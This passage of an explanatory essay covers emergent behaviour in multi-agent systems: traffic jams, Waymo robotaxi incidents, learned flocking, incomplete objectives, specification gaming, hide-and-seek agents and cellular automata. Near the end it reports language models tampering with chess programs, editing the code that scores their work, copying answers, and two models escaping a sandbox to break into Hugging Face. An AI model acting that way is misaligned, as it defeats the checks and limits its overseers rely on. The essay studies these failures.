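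where v is its speed, h is the distance to the car ahead, V(h) is the speed the driver considers right for that distance, and a measures how quickly the driver adjusts. In a long line of evenly spaced cars, small disturbances grow if V′(h), the change in preferred speed for each extra metre of distance, is greater than a/2.

Suppose drivers want to go 1 metre per second faster for each extra metre between them and the car ahead. The flow is stable only if a is greater than 2 per second, so drivers must correct most of a speed difference within about half a second. Drivers who adjust more slowly brake late and then have to brake harder than the driver ahead did, which passes a larger disturbance to the driver behind. On a nearly empty road, everyone drives at cruising speed whatever the distance, so V′(h) is close to zero and disturbances die out.

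The experiment shows that a delay in responding is enough to cause a jam, even with no obstacle and no doubt about who gives way. But the drivers were also aiming for a speed of 30 kilometres per hour, so the experiment isn't evidence that avoidance alone causes jams.

### Waymo's honking car park

In January 2024, the driverless taxi company Waymo introduced a feature that made its cars honk when another car reversed too close to them. The feature was meant to avoid low-speed collisions, according to the company's statement in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*. It relies on the other driver hearing the horn and stopping.

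Waymo also rented a car park beside blocks of flats at Second and Harrison Streets in San Francisco, where its empty cars waited and charged between rides. The honking there began on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. A neighbour, Randol White, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* that the cars honked several times a day and at all hours of the night. Another neighbour, the software engineer Sophia Tung, began livestreaming the car park on 5 August and noticed that the honking got worse when cars bunched up inside or queued back into the street.

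Waymo said that each car failed to recognise its neighbour as another Waymo and honked as it would at a human driver, according to NBC Bay Area. Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, told Tung's viewers that the honking feature made sense on public roads but had an unintended effect in car parks, ABC7 News reported. The horn is meant to alert distracted people, and there were almost none in the car park. Waymo told CBS News that it hadn't quite anticipated how often the feature would go off there.

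On Tuesday 13 August, Waymo announced that it had updated the software, but the cars honked again that night. Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024) reports Waymo's account that the update had stopped the honking inside the car park but led to a jam on the street outside. According to Tung in The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*, several cars missed the car park, drove into a cul-de-sac beside her building, got stuck behind one another and started honking. Waymo installed a second fix on Wednesday. It also closed the cul-de-sac to its cars and gave the neighbours ice cream.

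Early on Sunday 18 August, after a couple of quiet days, enough cars came back at once to form a queue in the road. When one of them reversed, the car behind it honked and backed away. This brought it too close to the next car, which did the same. In a queue of eight cars, one car reversing could make the other seven honk.

The first bout of honking and the Sunday chain have different causes. Cars reverse often in a car park, so even a single Waymo among human drivers would have honked more than usual there. The chain needed several cars with the same rule, because a car backing away from one Waymo triggered the rule in the next. The chain also happened outside the car park, where The Verge suggests the restrictions Waymo had added inside may not have applied. Waymo had silenced the horns in one place without changing how its cars responded to each other. ABC7 News reports that the company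 would like its cars to be able to identify other Waymos, which would come closer to addressing the cause. The honking had stopped by the time Nihalani appeared on the livestream on Monday 19 August.

### Fleets that stopped

Robotaxis have caused several much larger blockages since then, which news reports often describe in similar terms. Asking whether a car would have got stuck if it had been the only robotaxi in the city can help separate the effects of interaction between cars from ordinary faults.

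The trouble Waymo's cars had during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 came partly from interaction between them. A fire at a substation cut the power to about 30 per cent of the city and put out traffic lights there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts.

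Cars wait longer for help when requests arrive faster than remote operators can answer them. If 20 operators each answer a request every two minutes, they can handle 600 an hour between them. They can keep up with 500 requests an hour, but if 1,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 400 an hour, and a car that asks at the end of the first hour waits 40 minutes. Waymo's real figures may be very different. The company declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet.

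Stopping to ask for help is a sensible precaution for one car, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. But every car that stops takes up road space and staff time that other cars need. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith discusses pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He points out that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith wrote partly before Waymo gave its account, and some of his other explanations, such as a failure of wireless communications, were openly speculative.

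Smith also objects to the way engineers classify a stopped car. A widely used standard for automated driving refers to a "minimal risk condition" that a car should reach when it can't continue. He has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as this condition. Otherwise, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not might qualify as safe.

According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is hard to reconcile with the total Bay Area fleet of more than 800 that Jacobs gives in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The larger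 number might count stops instead of cars, since one car can stall several times.

Waymo's main technical response was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it does less to help cars that have already blocked one another.

On 6 December, two weeks before the power cut, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in the same city. Waymo's statement in California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) confirms that two of the cars, both empty, had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn. The third, coming the other way, seems to have stopped when it sensed them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). Staff had to drive the two cars away. Because the blockage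 began with a collision, it isn't a clear example of cars getting stuck by giving way to each other.

Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a video of two Waymos facing each other at a junction, both trying to turn, until one turned right and ended the standoff. This looks like mutual avoidance going wrong, but Waymo didn't comment, and the 21-second video can't show whether the cars were responding to each other or to something else.

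Other incidents would probably have happened to a lone car. In May 2026, empty Waymos circled the cul-de-sacs of an Atlanta neighbourhood. Fox News' *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood* attributes this to an apparent routing problem. Cars given the same bad route will gather in the same street even if they never respond to one another. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display, some for so long that their batteries ran out. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) blames traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures, which would have trapped any car.

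More than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, in what also looks like a system fault. Some passengers were stranded in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system malfunction" after a preliminary investigation, and that one passenger's screen showed a similar message. Police didn't elaborate and Baidu made no immediate comment, so the nature of the malfunction remained unclear.

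## What agents learn when the objective is incomplete

Waymo could silence its cars' horns because its engineers had added honking as a feature and could find it again. Learning agents may have no such feature. Their designer writes a cost function, the agents try different actions, and actions that lower the cost become more frequent. Training then determines how the agents behave, including every aspect of their behaviour that the cost function doesn't measure.

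### Learning to fly in one direction

Reynolds had to write a rule that made his boids line up. Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, asked what agents would learn if their score depended only on the distance to their neighbours. Their simulated agents move at constant speed on a plane without edges. If every point of the plane belongs to the nearest agent, an agent's neighbours are those whose territory borders on its own. At each step, the agent chooses a number β from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and turns to the direction of

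(1 − β)V + βR + noise

where V is the average heading of its neighbours and R points towards the middle of their positions. An agent that chooses 0 lines up with its neighbours, and one that chooses 1 heads for the middle of them.

The cost is

L(d) = 1/d − 2/√d

where d is the agent's mean distance to its neighbours.

| d | 1/d | 2/√d | L(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
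| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |

The best distance between agents is 1, where the formula's value is lowest. The first term grows without limit as agents crowd together, and beyond a distance of 1 the value rises slowly back towards zero. The formula doesn't include headings, so an agent gains nothing directly by flying the same way as the others.

Each agent learns using a table with 20 distance bands and 11 values of β. An entry Q estimates how much L will change if the agent chooses that β at that distance. When the actual change is c, the program replaces Q with Q + α(c − Q), where α starts at 0.005. For example, if Q is 0 and L falls by 0.1, the new entry is −0.0005. The agent usually picks the β with the lowest entry but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on.

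Brambati and colleagues measured order by treating each agent's heading as an arrow of length 1, averaging the arrows and taking the length of the result. It is 1 if everyone flies the same way and about 0.1 for 100 agents with random headings. After training, groups of 100 stayed together and reached about 0.95, which is also typical of wild starling flocks. This happened whether the agents shared one table or each kept its own, although agents with their own tables needed more training. In groups of 1,600, order stayed at about 0.94 with a shared table but reached only 0.84 with separate ones, and the group partly broke up. Some agents had not tried enough combinations of distance and β to find a good policy.

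### What the penalty for crowding contributes

Brambati and colleagues then removed the penalty for crowding. They replaced L(d) with L(d + 1), which moves its minimum to a distance of zero, so getting closer always helps. The agents learned to choose β near 1 and formed a compact swarm with no common direction.

Smaller shifts weaken the penalty for crowding without removing it, and agents still flocked at shifts up to about 0.6. At that shift, the cost is lowest (−1) at a distance of 0.4 and rises only to −0.92 when an agent sits exactly on top of its neighbours, so a fairly mild penalty was enough to produce a flock instead of a swarm.

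This is better evidence than boids provide that avoidance can produce alignment, because the agents weren't rewarded for alignment. It doesn't show that avoidance is enough, because the agents are also penalized for drifting apart. That penalty gives them a target distance, so their goal is bounded in distance and open-ended only in the direction of flight.

Alignment was also already among the available actions. An agent too close to its neighbours would do best to turn away, but no value of β allows that. Heading for the middle of the group makes the crowding worse, whereas aligning keeps the distances roughly the same while noise slowly moves the agents apart. Agents learn to align at short range because it is the better of these two options, and they might have learned something else if they could turn away.

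When neighbours were less than 0.2 units away, the agents learned to head straight for them. The agents moved 0.2 units per step, so one that steered hard towards a very close neighbour passed it and ended up further away. The effect largely disappeared when Brambati and colleagues cut the speed to 0.05. Nobody could have predicted this behaviour from the cost function alone, because it depended on the length of a step.

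The objective did not determine a single policy at distances beyond about 2, where different training runs produced different values of β. When Brambati and colleagues replaced the learned choices in that range with random ones, the agents still flocked. Many policies did equally well there, as long as they included some attraction.

### What the agents can sense and do

In an earlier experiment, agents learned to align their headings without any penalty for crowding. In *Learning to flock through reinforcement* (Durve, Peruani and Celani, 2019), each agent lost one point whenever it had fewer neighbours within a distance of one unit than at the previous step. An agent could sense only the angle between its heading and its neighbours' average heading, and it chose how far to turn.

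Durve and colleagues first put a single learner among 200 "teachers", agents with a fixed rule to turn towards their neighbours' average heading. The learner lost a neighbour at about one step in two before training and about one in ten afterwards. It had learned exactly the teachers' rule, although it was not rewarded for imitating them. Groups of learners with no teachers learned the same rule. When they could choose from the most finely spaced angles, they avoided losing neighbours about 97 per cent of the time.

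The results of the two experiments seem to conflict, since agents that only had to stay together swarmed in one and flocked in the other. Durve's agents probably flocked because they could not tell where their neighbours were and so could not steer towards them, which left matching headings as the best way to stay together. Durve and colleagues limit their conclusion to agents that perceive only their neighbours' velocity.

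The space also mattered, because Durve's agents moved in a box whose opposite edges joined, so they could not scatter to infinity. On an open plane, as Brambati and colleagues point out, a group that only aligns spreads out slowly forever, so it needs some attraction to stay together.

| Experiment | What raises the cost | Choice open to the agent | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brambati and colleagues, full cost | Being too far apart or too close | Align, approach, or a mixture | Flock |
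| Brambati and colleagues, shift of 1 | Being too far apart | Align, approach, or a mixture | Swarm |
| Durve and colleagues | Losing a neighbour | How far to turn, knowing only headings | Flock |

A score can also leave out the group entirely. In *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing* (2022), van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues evolved neural networks for simulated robots that had to move towards higher values of something in their surroundings, such as light. Each robot could sense the value only at its own position, along with the distance and heading of the nearest robot in each of four directions. A lone robot without memory can't tell from one reading which way is brighter.

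The robots had a definite target and were scored on the average value at their positions. Reaching the target alone would have earned them as much as travelling there together, but they still moved collectively, a means of reaching it that nobody had specified. The surroundings can also influence such behaviour. *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents* (2020) reports that groups of 60 learners developed very different degrees of alignment and cohesion in two foraging environments.

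### Why an omission can do harm

In these experiments the omissions were harmless, because nobody minded which way a flock flew. An omission matters more if the cost function leaves out something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved when this is certain to end badly. In their model, a person relies on a robot to change the world, and the person cares about more features of the world than the robot's objective includes. They assume that:

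- the person's utility, an overall score for the state of the world, rises whenever any one of the features rises;
- all the features draw on a shared resource, so once it runs out, more of one means less of another;
- the robot's objective rises with every feature it includes and ignores the others;
- the objective never changes, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it will go.

Their example is a system that recommends content to a platform's users. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, but because users' attention is limited, A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the system's objective is only A + B.

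Suppose A and B start at 1, C and D start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The system raises A and B together and takes the attention it needs equally from C and D.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Objective, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system does what its designer wanted. Lowering C from 7 to 6 frees enough attention to raise A from 1 to 3.74, so utility grows. Near the end, lowering C from 2 to 1 raises A by only 0.22. The designer would stop at 20, but the system continues because its own objective is still rising.

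The omitted features end up at their minimum. As long as C is above its minimum, the system can increase its objective by lowering C slightly and using the freed resource to raise A. It therefore cannot settle until C reaches its minimum.

In the table, the damage stops at 14.14 because C and D cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unlimited damage and needs two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, a robot with an incomplete objective will end up at or below any given level of utility, however low.

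A delivery robot that trades speed against caution meets these conditions. Let s and c be its speed and caution relative to an ordinary level, with s + c at most zero, and let utility be −e^(−s) − e^(−c). At the ordinary level, utility is −2. A robot whose objective includes only speed might reach s = 5 and c = −5, where utility is about −148, and it would keep giving up caution for more speed. A robot whose objective includes only caution does equally badly because it gives up all its speed, like the parked robot described earlier.

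### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the robot can always improve its objective by getting more of an included feature. An objective that the robot can fully meet breaks this assumption and gives the robot no reason to go further, but it doesn't protect the features that the designer left out. If the recommender only had to bring A + B to 10, it could stop with all four features at 5, for a utility of 20. But it could also stop with A at 10 and everything else at zero, for a utility of 10.

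Features may also support one another instead of competing. For example, pedestrians who have formed lanes can walk faster and meet fewer people head-on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows such joint gains only until the shared resource runs out. This assumption is reasonable for a platform competing for attention, but less obviously so for a robot in a half-empty warehouse.

Losses need not grow even when features compete. If the delivery robot's utility were s + c, each unit of speed gained would make up for a unit of caution lost, and utility would stay at zero. The theorem relies on trades that get steadily worse and on how far an omitted feature can fall. If the robot's caution could not go below −1, its utility would never drop below about −3.1.

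The most important limit in practice is probably how hard the system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe where a robot ends up after pushing its objective as far as possible, but their theorem doesn't predict when further optimisation starts to do harm. A recommender that stopped anywhere between the first and third rows of the table would leave its designer at least as well off as before. The theorem therefore implies that a system that has done well so far can start to do harm just by getting better at the same task, but not that every incomplete objective is harmful.

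### The remedies and their price

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that changes to the set-up can prevent the loss. One is to stop the robot from changing any feature that its objective omits, so that every gain in the objective is a real gain. In the example, however, C and D already use 98 of the 100 units of attention, so a recommender that had to keep them at 7 could not improve anything. A designer would also have to protect features that may be missing from the objective because nobody thought of them.

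Another remedy is to let the person change the objective while the robot works. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a great deal of a feature the objective omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The best response to such a robot is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume a robot that wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from an omitted feature goes into an included one.

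With such a robot, the person should choose the features that currently add the most utility per unit of the resource. In the recommender, a feature at level x adds 1/(2x) per unit, which is 0.5 for A and B at the start and about 0.07 for C and D. A + B is therefore the right objective at first. Once all four features reach 5, they add equal utility per unit, and the person should stop the robot.

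The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and if it doesn't interfere when the person tries to change its objective. The person must also know what they care about most in each new situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limits on human rationality as a topic for further work.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the objective includes only the features with the highest and lowest returns, and the robot keeps the rest fixed. In the first round, the objective includes A and C, and the recommender moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. A second round does the same for B and D, and utility reaches 20. However, the robot has to meet the requirements of both remedies.

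Lawyers and economists know a similar problem from employment contracts, which can't cover every situation that may arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that rewards are also incomplete for fundamental reasons, not merely because of poor engineering. People fill the gaps in a contract partly by considering what their community thinks is wrong. The paper proposes technical tools that would make AI systems also take the community's disapproval of an action into account, even though their written reward leaves it out.

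### The vacuum cleaner that drove backwards

A popular anecdote about a Roomba that learned to drive backwards illustrates an incomplete objective. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, traces the story to a single tweet by someone using the name Custard Smingleigh. The list's three-sentence entry gives no training time, number of trials or measurements. The story is plausible, but it can't show how reliably a robot would learn this trick, or whether it would find another one if it had bumpers all round.

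Better documented cases have the same structure. In 2004 Peter Vamplew trained a Lego robot to follow a path, rewarding it for staying on the path. The robot could turn left, turn right or go forward, but had no action for reversing. It learned to move backwards along the straight part of the path by alternating left and right turns, so it never had to deal with a bend.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles. If each lap took the bicycle 30 metres closer and then 30 metres further away, the agent earned credit for 30 metres of progress without having to reach the goal.

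An agent that tries to avoid losing can behave even more like the parked robot. Tom Murphy's 2013 program for playing Nintendo games paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose, which kept the game from ending in defeat.

*Specification Gaming Examples* defines specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post that introduced the list, restricts the term to solutions that are clearly hacks and excludes ones that are merely poor. Dozens of entries show that such behaviour occurs with many kinds of agents and learning methods. They don't show how common it is, because nobody submits experiments in which the agent did what its designer intended.

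### Hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment on learned strategies from this period gave agents what amounts to an avoidance rule, "do not be seen", and opponents who were also learning. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps and fixed walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

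At each step the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody scored. The only other part of the reward was a 10-point penalty for leaving the play area, so agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

| Stage | New strategy | When it appeared |
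|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | At the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | After about 25 million games |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 75 million games later |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | About 10 million games later |
| 5 | Seekers ride boxes to the shelter | After 380 million games in all |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before they build | Afterwards |

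The sequence shows how feedback between learners differs from feedback between boids. Shelters fully protected the hiders until the seekers learned to use ramps, and locking the ramps away restored that protection until the seekers learned to ride boxes. The hiders' scoring rule stayed the same, but the behaviour that earned points kept changing because the seekers' policy was part of the hiders' environment.

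Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The seekers got past it because agents in the simulation moved by applying a force to themselves, and could do so even when they were not standing on the ground. A seeker that climbed a locked ramp onto a box could therefore grab the box and slide across the floor on it, which Baker and colleagues call "surfing". According to OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the researchers had not known that the simulation supported some of the agents' strategies. Baker told Quanta Magazine that they had not expected box surfing.

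*Specification Gaming Examples* quotes OpenAI's account of other flaws the agents found. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Hiders also exploited the way the program handled contact between objects to push ramps out of the play area. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them upwards.

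Box surfing came from a difference between the simulated world and the one the researchers had in mind, not from an incomplete objective like the backwards Roomba's. The researchers wanted the seekers to find the hiders, and the seekers did. Running off with a box is closer to a case of an incomplete objective, because it kept the hiders out of sight but spoiled the game. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a term to the reward.

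The experiment is strong evidence that a simple score can lead to complex behaviour. All three main training runs went through the stages, and other versions of the game also led agents to use tools. But the complexity depended on the surroundings. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes just used boxes as movable shields.

Competition also mattered more than a search for novelty. Baker and colleagues rewarded other agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in. These agents moved boxes a good deal when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it depended on everything an agent could observe, presumably because almost any small change then counted as new.

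Baker and colleagues expect no further stages in this hide-and-seek environment, where the possible strategies are inherently limited, and they don't claim it is open-ended. The skills agents learned were also rather specific. Agents with hide-and-seek experience learned faster and did better than both comparison groups on three of five new tasks with the same boxes and ramps. They did no better at building a shelter around a cylinder, although they had practised building shelters in hide-and-seek.

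### Models that exploit their tests

Incomplete objectives affect language models as well as agents in toy worlds. Developers often train a model on a reward that approximates human approval, which is itself only a proxy for a good answer. Models trained this way may write overly long answers or agree with a user's mistakes. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that such training can make a model's answers more persuasive to human judges even when the answers are wrong.

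Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can reach the same result faster. The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing, whereas a reasoning model can read the files that define a task, work out how the program will score it, and look for a shortcut in a single attempt.

In 2025 the research group Palisade Research asked reasoning models to win at chess against a stronger opponent. Some of them tried to delete or modify the opponent's chess program. The instruction to win did not include playing by the rules, which a person would normally take for granted, so it was incomplete in much the same way as a reward for moving fast and keeping the bumper untouched.

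METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported similar behaviour the same year in tasks from software development and AI research. Models changed the code that tested or scored their work, or copied an existing solution that they were supposed to reproduce on their own. Some checked the task files for a precomputed answer and returned it if there was one. These cases are closer to practical use than the chess games, because companies use models to write software and often judge the result by whether it passes tests.

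Passing the tests is no longer reliable evidence of a real solution in such cases, so researchers have looked for other ways to detect shortcuts. A method called TRACE relies on exploiting a loophole usually taking less work than solving the problem. It cuts off a model's written reasoning at successive points to measure how early the model can produce an answer that passes. If a task normally takes 40 steps of reasoning and a model can pass after four, it has probably found a shortcut. The method would be weaker where the honest solution is also short, or where the loophole is as hard to find as the answer.

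A more serious case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems. Two models escaped their sandbox, a closed-off environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently after the solution to a test in ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on.

The models could have passed with a stolen solution, without showing that they could solve the problem. But OpenAI had run them without guardrails for the test, which was about attacks on computers. The incident is therefore much better evidence of what such models can do than of how often models in ordinary use would behave this way.

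## In what sense the behaviour is unpredictable

The researchers at OpenAI did not expect their hide-and-seek agents to ride on boxes, but once they saw it, they could explain it from the way the simulation applied forces. A weather forecaster may understand the atmosphere very well and still be unable to say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. People call both outcomes unpredictable, but in different senses. At least five senses of the word matter for systems with simple rules.

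| Sense | Why prediction fails | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | Nobody worked out what the rules would do together | Running a simulation |
| Sensitive | Nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly | Finer measurement, for a while |
| Irreducible | No method is much quicker than running the system | A faster computer |
| Hard or undecidable | No method answers every case quickly, or at all | A narrower question |
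| Unpredictable in detail | Each individual path depends on many accidents | Asking about averages |

A system can be unpredictable in one of these senses and quite predictable in the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Outcomes that nobody foresaw

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated agents that start in separate rooms. Each has to reach a target in the other's room through a doorway wide enough for only one agent. An agent loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching its target. Altmann and colleagues derived each agent's policy without considering the other agent, so each takes the shortest path. Because both start at the same distance from the door, they arrive together and block each other permanently.

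In another layout, one agent can end up following the other from coin to coin, always arriving too late to collect any. Both problems occurred with agents that planned their routes and with agents that learned from rewards.

The jam involves no difficult mathematics, and anyone who puts both agents in the same simulation will see it almost at once. A sceptic could say the same about many surprises attributed to emergence, and would often be right. For example, a simulation of a car park full of Waymos would probably have shown them honking.

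But a simulation reveals a failure only if somebody thinks to simulate the situation that causes it. Kunz's flocking robots failed because children in the audience wore the same colours as the robots, and a simulation without those children would have shown the robots flocking normally. Rare failures are also easy to miss. Suppose a fleet jams from one starting arrangement in 10,000. A designer who simulates 1,000 random arrangements has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no jam, and needs to simulate about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

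### Small differences that grow

In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting conditions grow so quickly that they soon ruin the forecast. Suppose a designer's measurement of a robot's starting position is wrong by one millionth of a metre, and the error doubles at each step. After 10 steps it is about a millimetre. After 20 steps it is about 1.05 metres, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten steps.

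Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, points out that a chaotic system can still be very simple. His example involves stretching and folding a region of the plane, but ordinary decimals show the same thing. Multiplying 0.314159 by ten and dropping the digit before the decimal point gives 0.14159, and repeating the procedure gives 0.4159. Any error grows tenfold at each step, so a forecast t steps ahead needs about t digits of the starting number. With those digits the forecast is trivial, because the first digit after four steps, for example, is the fifth digit of the starting number.

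Avoidance can make small errors grow, depending on the rest of the system. When two people meet almost head-on, a difference of one centimetre may determine whether they pass on the left or the right, and a moment later each is half a metre from where they would otherwise have been. If both are walking to particular doors, most of that difference disappears by the time they arrive. If they have no destination, nothing brings the two possible paths back together. The lack of a target can therefore make a system more sensitive to small differences, although this is an inference from the geometry, not an experimental result.

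Other rules make differences shrink. If each bird in a flock averages its velocity with those of its neighbours, the range of velocities cannot widen, because an average lies between the values averaged.

### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without one

Even someone who knows a system's starting conditions exactly may have to work through every step to predict its behaviour. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many computational steps as the system itself goes through. He contrasts such systems with the orbit of an idealised planet, for which a formula gives the position at any later time.

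His main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is either 1 or 0, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 256 possible rules. Here are two of them:

| Left cell, cell itself, right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
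| Rule 184 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule's number is its row of outcomes read as a binary number. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld describe Rule 184 as a simple model of one-lane traffic. If 1 is a car and 0 is empty road, a car moves one cell to the right when that cell is empty and otherwise stays put to avoid a collision. The rule combines collision avoidance with an instruction to keep moving right.

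The flow of this traffic can be calculated without simulating each step. Flow is the total number of cells that all the cars advance per step, divided by the number of cells in the road. Fukś derived a formula for it in *Exact results for deterministic cellular automata traffic models*, assuming a very long road with cars in random starting positions. If ρ is the fraction of cells that contain cars, the flow under Rule 184 eventually settles at ρ when ρ is below one half, and at 1 − ρ when it is above.

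At a density of 0.3, the jams dissolve and every car moves at every step, so the flow is 0.3. At a density of 0.7, each gap lets one car move per step. Gaps make up 0.3 of the road, so the flow is again 0.3, but the average car moves at only 43 per cent of steps. If cars can travel up to m cells per step, the change from free flow to lasting jams comes at a density of 1/(m + 1). Fukś also derived a formula for the flow at each step as it approaches its final value, which agreed well with simulations of 100,000 cells. For a wider family of traffic rules, Kujala and Lukka's *Exact limiting solutions for certain deterministic traffic rules* gives an efficient way to calculate the exact final flow from a particular starting arrangement.

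Rule 110 is just as short, but nobody has found a comparable formula for it. From a single 1, it produces the rows 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, and the pattern keeps growing to the left. Other starting rows produce small patterns, often called particles, that travel along the row and change when they meet. Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004) that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, as Wolfram had conjectured in 1985. For any computer program, there is a starting row that makes Rule 110 carry out an equivalent calculation.

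Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether a computer program will eventually stop. Rule 110 can imitate any program, so no general method can determine, for every starting row, whether a particular particle will ever appear. Questions like this are called undecidable. Unlike the unpredictability of chaos, this limit remains even when the starting row is known exactly.

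### What this means for a finite system

According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, Cook's proof requires an infinite row with two different repeating patterns that extend forever to the left and right, and nobody knows whether the result holds for a finite starting pattern.

A finite automaton has no undecidable questions of this kind. A closed ring of 20 two-state cells has 1,048,576 possible states, so within that many steps it must return to an earlier state and begin to repeat itself. Running the ring until it repeats is therefore enough to find out whether a certain pattern will ever appear. With 100 cells, the limit is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion steps per second about 40 trillion years. Many runs may repeat much sooner, but a decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice.

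Moore similarly showed how a physical system, a single particle bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors, could carry out any computation. Nearby paths in his main example separate more slowly than in a typical chaotic system, so undecidability does not depend on rapid growth of errors. But the digits of the particle's position have to store all the computation's data, which takes unlimited precision. In a real apparatus, even a tiny vibration would destroy most of those digits.

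Undecidability also implies little about the near future. In *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata*, Theyssier (2021) distinguishes predicting a cell's state after a given number of steps from determining whether the cell will ever reach a given state. He notes that Cook's first proof settled the question of eventual behaviour for Rule 110 but gave no information about the difficulty of predicting a fixed number of steps. For some automata, fixed-step prediction is easy even though the question about the unlimited future is undecidable. Theyssier also constructs automata for which fixed-step prediction is hard but the unlimited question is decidable. A designer who wants to know what a fleet will do in the next hour needs a fixed-step prediction.

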